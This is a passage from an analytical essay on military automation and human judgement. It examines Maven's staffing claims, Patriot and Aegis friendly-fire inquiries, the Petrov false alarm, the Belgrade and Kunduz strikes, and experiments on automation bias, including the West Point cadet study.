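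### When the organisation suits the problem

Lindsay studied a special operations unit in Iraq where software made it easy to store, combine and display intelligence about suspects. Staff assembled this intelligence into a "target intelligence package", which was usually a PowerPoint slide. According to Baker's summary of the study, once a suspect had a slide, it became much harder to question whether he should be a target. His file grew as more people worked on it, and the unit had more ways to add to a file than to check it. Staff grew reluctant to ask whether a man on the list was a potential ally, or not an enemy at all, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt.

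The work had shifted, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect, but much of it now consisted of making the case for a raid. According to Lindsay, one special operations unit persisted in counterproductive behaviour in 2008 because it had an insular culture and operated in an ambiguous environment.

According to Lindsay, similar technology helped in 1940 and did harm in Iraq because the way it was managed fit the problem in the first case but not in the second. A problem is "constrained" if it is stable and well understood, and "unconstrained" if it is ambiguous or keeps changing. An organisation can manage its information systems through formal, central rules or let users adapt them as they go. Central management suits a constrained problem, and user adaptation suits an unconstrained one. The other two combinations make performance worse.

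| | Constrained problem | Unconstrained problem |
|---|---|---|
| Central rules | Performance improves (British air defence, 1940) | Performance suffers (special operations unit in Iraq, 2008) |
| Users adapt the system | Performance suffers (bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999) | Performance improves (FalconView) |

FalconView is a mapping program for planning flights. Its users drove its design, which brought them into conflict with the military bureaucracy.

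A theory of this kind can easily become circular if someone infers from a victory that the fit must have been good. The British case mostly avoids this problem, because anyone could have seen before the battle that German bombers had to cross the sea to reach Britain, and Fighter Command had practised its reporting system for years. The failure at night also fits the theory, because the problem changed and the organisation needed time to adapt. The special operations case is less secure, since an "insular culture" is much easier to identify after things have gone wrong.

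If Lindsay is right, the question of whether automation improves decisions has no general answer. That is stronger support for the claim that well-run institutions matter than for the claim that judgement matters, because an armed force can employ many thoughtful people and still do badly if its information system suits a different problem from the one it faces.

### Twenty people against two thousand

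One recent comparison appears to contradict the idea that technology only moves human work rather than reducing it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With Maven and a cell of roughly 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's "time-critical targeting cell", reputedly the most efficient in US military history. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

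The apparent hundredfold cut in staff, which would be hard to reconcile with Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, almost certainly comes from comparing two numbers that count different things. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article that Orban wrote during the 2003 war, describes the cell as a team of 25. Probasco gives no breakdown or source for the 2,000, but it probably comes from the Air Force's summary of the war, which lists 1,966 people in the entire air operations centre that the cell belonged to. They supported an air war of 41,404 sorties, including refuelling and the control of airspace. The quick strikes that the cell existed for were a small part of this. The summary lists 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other mobile or important ones, or about 28 a day in total.

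The Maven cell had 20 people and the other cell had 25, but comparing only these numbers understates Maven's advantage. The 25 relied on others in the centre for intelligence and aircraft, and they consulted other planners before every attack. Some of the centre's 1,966 people should therefore be counted too, but there is no public figure for how many.

The corps's 20 people also had help from at least 21 companies, and by some accounts as many as 70, which worked on the software and updated it in 90-day cycles. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. The soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. Deciding when to stop trusting the software is clearly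 a new task for human judgement, although it may not take many people.

Later accounts have made the comparison sound more exact than it was. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the 2003 cell needed over 2,000 support staff to work effectively. Tech Brew described these staff as 2,000 intelligence analysts. CSIS quotes Probasco's passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, gave a more modest figure. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which cites The Economist, he said on a podcast that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower.

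Even a tenfold cut in staff counts strongly against the view that automation always needs more people. Whether it leaves less time for judgement depends on what the staff who were cut had been doing. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer in 2026 that before this technology people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, this means 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. If software did all the gathering, a staff of 200 could give each target more than three times as much thought as before, while a staff of 20 could give it a third as much. Cukor's percentages were surely a rough impression, but they show that a large cut in staff can allow more careful decisions, though a very large one probably would not.

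The effect on human work depends largely on whether commanders keep the number of targets the same, and they seem unlikely to. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. Baker calculates that a cell of 20 people would then have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target.

### What the 2003 cell achieved

The corps measured itself against a cell admired for its speed. Orban quotes an officer who said the cell could get support to special operations teams within two or three minutes. It was this fast partly because other people had made some of the judgements beforehand. Major General Stanley McChrystal explained in 2003, in remarks reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that urgent targets still had a legal review, but a much faster one, because they fitted criteria that planners had thought out in advance.

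The cell worked quickly, but the strikes had poor results. Human Rights Watch (2003) found that 50 strikes on top Iraqi leaders killed none of the intended targets and dozens of civilians. The Air Force's summary also lists 50 missions against leadership targets. Matching this cell's performance is an achievement if the aim is to strike quickly, but it is little evidence that the strikes were worth making.

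The exercises could not have answered that question. Units in Scarlet Dragon fired live rounds at practice targets, with no civilians nearby. The corps's commander judged progress by how efficient targeting was, and C4ISRNET reported that the corps could eventually complete a "target pass" in under a minute. Probasco set out to explain how the corps had built the software, not to measure its mistakes. The little evidence from real strikes is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not establish that the AI caused the increase.

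The 2003 cell did, however, allow a rare comparison between people who used the same technology but judged differently. Baker describes a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who found that British officers led some of the shifts in the air operations centre. American leaders tended to press ahead, while the British went back over the risks and benefits before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

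This is the best historical evidence here that human judgement is valuable when machines are fast, but Fyfe could not assign officers to shifts at random. The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, which may partly explain the result. A complete comparison would also need to count the valid targets that escaped while the officers deliberated.

### How far the past is a guide

A historian's choice of cases can determine the conclusion. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XII-9*, a published discussion of Lindsay's book, the scholars Biddle and Dunn Cavelty both complain that the reasons for selecting its four cases are unclear. Other cases show machines simply removing human work. Automatic loaders let the Soviet army cut its tank crews from four to three, and electronic navigation took the navigator out of most cockpits. These changes needed some extra maintenance, but no well-known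 book argues that they made human judgement more valuable.

Counting staff is also a poor way to measure judgement. The air operations centre had 672 people before the 2003 war and 1,966 two days into it. The obvious explanation for the increase is the start of the war, rather than the roughly sevenfold rise in bandwidth over the same period. Only about 43% of the people in the centre had received formal training for that kind of work, so a threefold increase in staff may have produced a much smaller increase in good decisions.

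The same caution applies to the third wave. Harper reported 100,000 Maven users, about five times CSIS's figure for May 2025. This growth suggests that headquarters have not emptied, but it doesn't show how many jobs remain, since a user may only be looking at a map. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that engineers and data scientists embedded at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools in two weeks. One tool took 15 seconds to write a daily summary that had previously taken four to five hours of work. About half of the tools were still in use months later. Work clearly moved from the people who wrote summaries to the people who wrote software, but AI now also writes software well.

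The main reason to doubt that this pattern will continue is that machines may take over judgement as well. Radar could not decide which of two conflicting reports was right, and a truck engine could not choose a destination. Igloo White's computers came closer to interpreting what they received, but a herd of animals could mislead them. Each time a machine took over one part of a decision, people could move to another part. Machines have now taken over much of the action, the data and the prediction, which leaves judgement. If AI agents start to do that too, as some already do in tests, Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme has no other part for people to move to.

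## What inquiries into mistaken attacks and false alarms found

For now, a person still has to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are very badly suited to this job. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She suggested that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be, which is close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay later claimed about war. But she also thought that automation makes the operator worse at the job.

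### The job that automation leaves

If designers think operators are unreliable, they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". This work is mostly monitoring the system and stepping in when it fails.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

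Stepping in is even harder, because skills fade without use and an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to intervene within a minute has no time to do that.

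Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no good basis, even with practice, for deciding which ones to accept.

Her remedies include regular hands-on control, simulators, and training in general strategies instead of fixed responses. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds.

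Her paper is a short argument with few figures, but readers can check it against accident inquiries. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (*Military Times*, 2026) makes a similar argument about weapons. It calls a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure".

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

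On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew believed the display and fired.

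Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and the Tornado's ordinary descent happened to meet them. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

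Other people's mistakes had left the Patriot crew with little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a basic identification signal that all the allied aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted signal had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Planners had also drawn up the Tornado's route home without accounting for the Patriots' positions.

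Commanders wanted a further check before any more launches. According to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, the batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

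US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, that their agreement made them more confident, and that the centre ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley's account implies that a precaution meant to give people more control helped cause the accident, while Central Command's implies that the operators treated each other's reports as independent evidence even though they were all using the same type of system.

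Hawley blames the Army's overconfidence after the 1991 Gulf War, when it reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. He had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought such trust suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

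Given those numbers, it would be dangerous for an operator to trust an alarm even from very accurate software. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for an enemy missile. It would be right about 99.99% of flights, but it would also raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft.

The panel recommended more operator control. It also noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

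### The *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, which was in the air for seven minutes. After Captain Will Rogers learned of it, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He fired, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

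The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe concluded that Aegis had collected accurate data. The aircraft was climbing and transmitting an identification code that did not mark it as a fighter, but the crew came to believe that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

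The F-14 label probably came from an operator who had pointed an identification device at the airfield and picked up a military code from another aircraft. The device had to be moved by hand to follow the airliner. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the label. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away or a little closer, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds, Rogers decided to fire. Three others on watch agreed that the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently.

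Crowe argued that none of these mistakes was decisive. He reasoned that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label, because it was unidentified, flying straight at a ship in battle and ignoring repeated warnings. His argument is plausible for the label but less so for the altitude, which he said could be a significant indicator. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. His ship had less capable equipment but was also under less pressure.

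Crowe had a stake in the findings he reviewed. He had told the public that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but the investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe's review mainly blamed Iran. In 1992, he acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters.

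Fogarty thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The ship's watch organisation and data displays made this more likely. Senior officers did not confirm important reports before passing them to the captain, and Crowe recommended that they do so in future. He also suggested that the large displays could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the crew had to work out from changing numbers. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the water level. The Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

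### Similar machines in two armed services

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, compares Patriot with Aegis. Both systems have settings that range from manual identification to automatic firing, which a person can halt. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. For Aegis, the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and its 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can make people rely too much or too little on a machine.

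The comparison is good evidence that two services can use similar machines very differently, but its account of the *Vincennes* is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. They repeated the claim in 2026 as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. According to Crowe's review in the US Department of Defense report, Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It supplied correct altitudes, which somebody misread or misreported. Telling the crew to trust the machine more would not have helped much, because they thought they were reporting what it showed.

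The two systems also had different jobs. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion, and the Army may have relied more on automation partly for that reason. The *Vincennes*, by contrast, was in waters that airliners crossed every day. No one gives figures for how often each service got such decisions right, so the accidents cannot show which approach is safer.

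The Navy's approach has since failed again. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and hit one. The ship had identified that jet as an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's first sign of serious trouble came when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had earlier labelled a missile, and somebody then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

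Crowe had found Rogers's decision reasonable, but the *Gettysburg* investigators called the decision by that ship's captain "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reported, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. According to Janes, the Navy's explanation included too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people on board did not push back hard enough.

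### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

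No Soviet inquiry report is public, so the story rests mainly on interviews that Petrov gave years later and a retired general's memoirs. By Petrov's account, the system rated the warning as highly reliable. He doubted it because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and because he knew the system was new and had flaws. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected the missiles that early. He had a few minutes to decide and was far from certain.

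Petrov was reasoning much as a Patriot operator should have in Iraq. If real attacks are extremely rare, most alarms will be false even from a good system. He also had the kind of knowledge that Bainbridge thought operators lose. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions. He later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought the others had learned to give and obey orders.

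Popular accounts often exaggerate what Petrov could have done. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have decided if he had reported the warning as real. His reasoning would also have been wrong in the case that mattered most, a small attack meant to destroy the Soviet leadership before it could respond.

Human judgement does not guarantee caution. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders from air defence officers shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

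### Belgrade in 1999 and Kunduz in 2015

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs worked perfectly. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July. (China has never accepted the explanation.)

The CIA wanted to hit a Yugoslav government office that bought and sold arms. CIA officers knew the street address but not exactly where the building was. One of them estimated the location from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, using a method that soldiers learn for land navigation. The method can give a rough position but isn't precise enough for choosing where to drop a bomb. The officer picked a building about 300 metres from the right one. None of the three maps the CIA relied on showed the embassy at its current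 site, and satellite pictures showed no flag or other sign that the building was an embassy.

Later checks should have caught the mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had updated the military and intelligence databases. Staff who compared the target with the lists of protected sites therefore found nothing wrong, and each check made the target seem safer to strike without adding new information.

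The people involved had days to catch the mistake. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms office and telephoned military staff in Europe to say so. He did not know it was an embassy, and his doubts did not lead anyone to stop the strike. Tenet said this was the only target the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, so the people who proposed it had little experience of proposing targets.

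On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing or a list of protected sites, and some of their communications equipment then failed. The aircraft had moved from its planned position to avoid a possible missile, and from its new position the targeting system pointed the crew to an open field. They chose the nearest large building that seemed to match the description they had.

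The system had given the crew a wrong answer, but it pointed to the correct building shortly afterwards, when the aircraft moved closer. According to General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, the crew stayed fixed on the description and did not rely on the system. Before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters. The headquarters had a list that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match.

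### Who faced discipline

Inquiries also reveal whom armed forces punish. Elish feared that the nearest operator would take the blame for failures that began elsewhere.

| Event | Deaths | Known consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | 0 | Petrov received a reprimand for failing to keep his log, by his own account |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | 290 | None; the defence secretary withdrew one officer's letter of censure |
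| Chinese embassy, 1999 | 3 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | None |
| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | 1 | None; an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer directing the battalion |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Administrative penalties for 16 people, including a general; no criminal charges |
| F/A-18 over the Red Sea, 2024 | 0 | The Navy removed the ship's captain and has not disclosed any other penalties |

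In the Tornado case, investigators found no negligence and nobody faced charges, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Hawley reported the reprimand in the F/A-18 case and thought it unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the crews punished either.

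Armed forces mostly excused people who had only minutes to decide and penalised those who had longer, although the *Gettysburg* is an exception. The penalties were unrelated to the number of deaths. Politics may also have influenced them, because China and Médecins Sans Frontières could both demand an answer.

These cases give only limited support to Elish's fear that the people nearest to the machine will take the blame. The Patriot operators and the crew of the *Vincennes* escaped formal punishment, but official blame did not fall on anyone more responsible either. As far as the public record shows, nobody faced discipline for the broad criteria in Patriot's software or for the cuts to its training. All seven people whom the CIA penalised worked for the agency, although the Pentagon's databases also had the embassy in the wrong place.

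The United States was more willing to pay compensation than to assign blame. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid China $28 million for the damage and paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families. In 1996, without admitting liability, it had agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

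### Whether having a person there made the difference

A person was in a position to intervene in every one of these cases. Petrov may have helped to prevent a catastrophe. The crew of the *Vincennes* misinterpreted accurate data, and the crew at Kunduz ignored a correct location. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the machine's mistake. In Belgrade, people made the error themselves, without a machine recommendation. Knowing that a human was in the loop would not have helped anyone predict which of these outcomes would occur.

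What people knew and what they could do about it seems to explain more. Petrov knew how his system might fail, and he reported directly to his superiors. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had days to act but no power to stop the strike. The officer on the *Vincennes* who suggested a commercial flight had neither the time nor the support to pursue the idea. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but it lacked information from other units and practice in questioning what its screen showed. These differences fit the conditions for meaningful approval described earlier, but a handful of famous cases can only suggest such a pattern.

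The Patriot cases support Bainbridge's argument fairly well. A more automated system needed operators who could tell when it was wrong, but the Army gave them less training. General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer and that such mistakes still occurred in tests. The *Vincennes* fits Bainbridge's argument less well because its crew was overloaded rather than bored.

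Her diagnosis doesn't lead to a simple remedy. The approval step added after the Tornado was lost did not save White. After his death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more mistaken launches in the war, but no more enemy missiles arrived either, so it is not known whether permission would have come in time. Researchers can test more directly how people respond to a machine's advice, by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

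The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 war, and nobody investigated the cases in which they did not fire. The panel judged eight of the nine engagements of enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles did any damage. If crews had waited longer before trusting an alarm, the three airmen might have survived, but an enemy missile might also have got through. No inquiry has worked out how likely it was that a missile would have got through.

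## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Researchers can give people wrong advice in a laboratory and count how often they follow it. They cannot run a similar test of whether a better-trained crew would have prevented the loss of the Tornado.

### Wrong advice beside accurate instruments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran some of the early experiments in the 1990s, with NASA's support. In one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

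The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and the students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students made errors of commission by following an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

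The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. But this scoring treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on any other event, the students would have been better off without the aid. This could be the case for a headquarters that thinks striking a food store is much worse than missing an ammunition dump.

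The students followed the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Doubting a machine apparently does little to prevent errors unless it leads people to check the gauge. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's team then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The team told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and told others that they had to. It taught others about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Only the lesson about errors had a measurable effect. It cut the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still more than two in five. Nothing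 the team tried reduced errors of omission.

Having a second crew member did not help, which weakens the case that two signatures are safer than one. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and an officer whose only job was to check might do better.

Experiments conflict on whether accountability makes people more careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, reports that a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that accountability improved performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at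 Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the decision was theirs made no difference, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score helped. On this evidence, telling an officer "you are responsible" is easy but unreliable, and changing the information the officer sees may help more.

### A little knowledge of AI

Most of this research used small groups and civilian tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features hidden.

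In about eight rounds in nine, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They scored everyone on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, rose to a peak of 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

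The curve has the predicted shape, but it is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it appears because it counts every change of answer, including the changes from wrong to right that good advice should produce. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 people got both knowledge questions fully right. A more persuasive result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

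### The West Point study

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice. They therefore counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could compare the aircraft with a picture guide.

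| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

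The 3.9% and 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 errors in all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Because the researchers randomised the advice, it should have been wrong in about half of the rounds, or 258. Twenty errors in 258 rounds is 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. Kahn and colleagues get 8.3% and 18.2% from 870 wrong-advice rounds across both groups, so their adjustment for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background makes little difference.

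The 8.3% is the relevant figure for a commander who wants to know how often a bad recommendation will mislead an officer. It is a rough estimate because the cadets made so few errors, and the true rate could plausibly be from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion when someone keeps their answer after correct advice. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The numbers probably don't support this. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 "rejections" would make up almost nine in ten of those rounds. More likely, most of those cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. So the similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are very weak evidence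 that cadets are as averse to algorithms as everyone else.

The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when it had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a human hardly mattered (6.5% against 6.1%). Neither description made a significant difference to the comparable public. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates of change about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

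It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but the only evidence of testing in this experiment was a sentence on a screen, and both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Officers in a headquarters will also have to rely on what others tell them about the software. If the test report is out of date or covers the wrong terrain, an officer who carefully matches their trust to the report will still be confident in wrong advice.

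### Other explanations for the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but such knowledge could still affect how people respond to the machine's advice. The public also came from nine countries, and the cadets had a small incentive to take part, worth 0.1% of their course marks.

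The practice scores are a bigger worry. With only two possible answers, 52% is about what people would get by tossing a coin, so many members of the public must have been guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to listen to an adviser, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been reasonable. Adjusting for practice scores deals with part of this problem, and the gap remained after the adjustment.

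The same analysis found no sign that people with more AI background made fewer of these errors. This weakens the idea that West Point's lessons on AI were responsible. Other military training, the academy's selective admissions, or cadets trying harder could also be responsible. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach only some cadets, chosen at random, as Skitka's team did with its students.

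The cadets were also students filling in a 12-minute survey. Defense One (2026) highlighted the idea that the pressures of battle might make officers more willing to trust faulty advice, but a seven-second time limit reproduces those pressures only weakly. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice. In a headquarters, the software often goes first, and an analyst who looks only at the buildings it flags will not see one it failed to flag. Teaching did not reduce this kind of error in Skitka's experiment.

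### Officers who approve what they distrust

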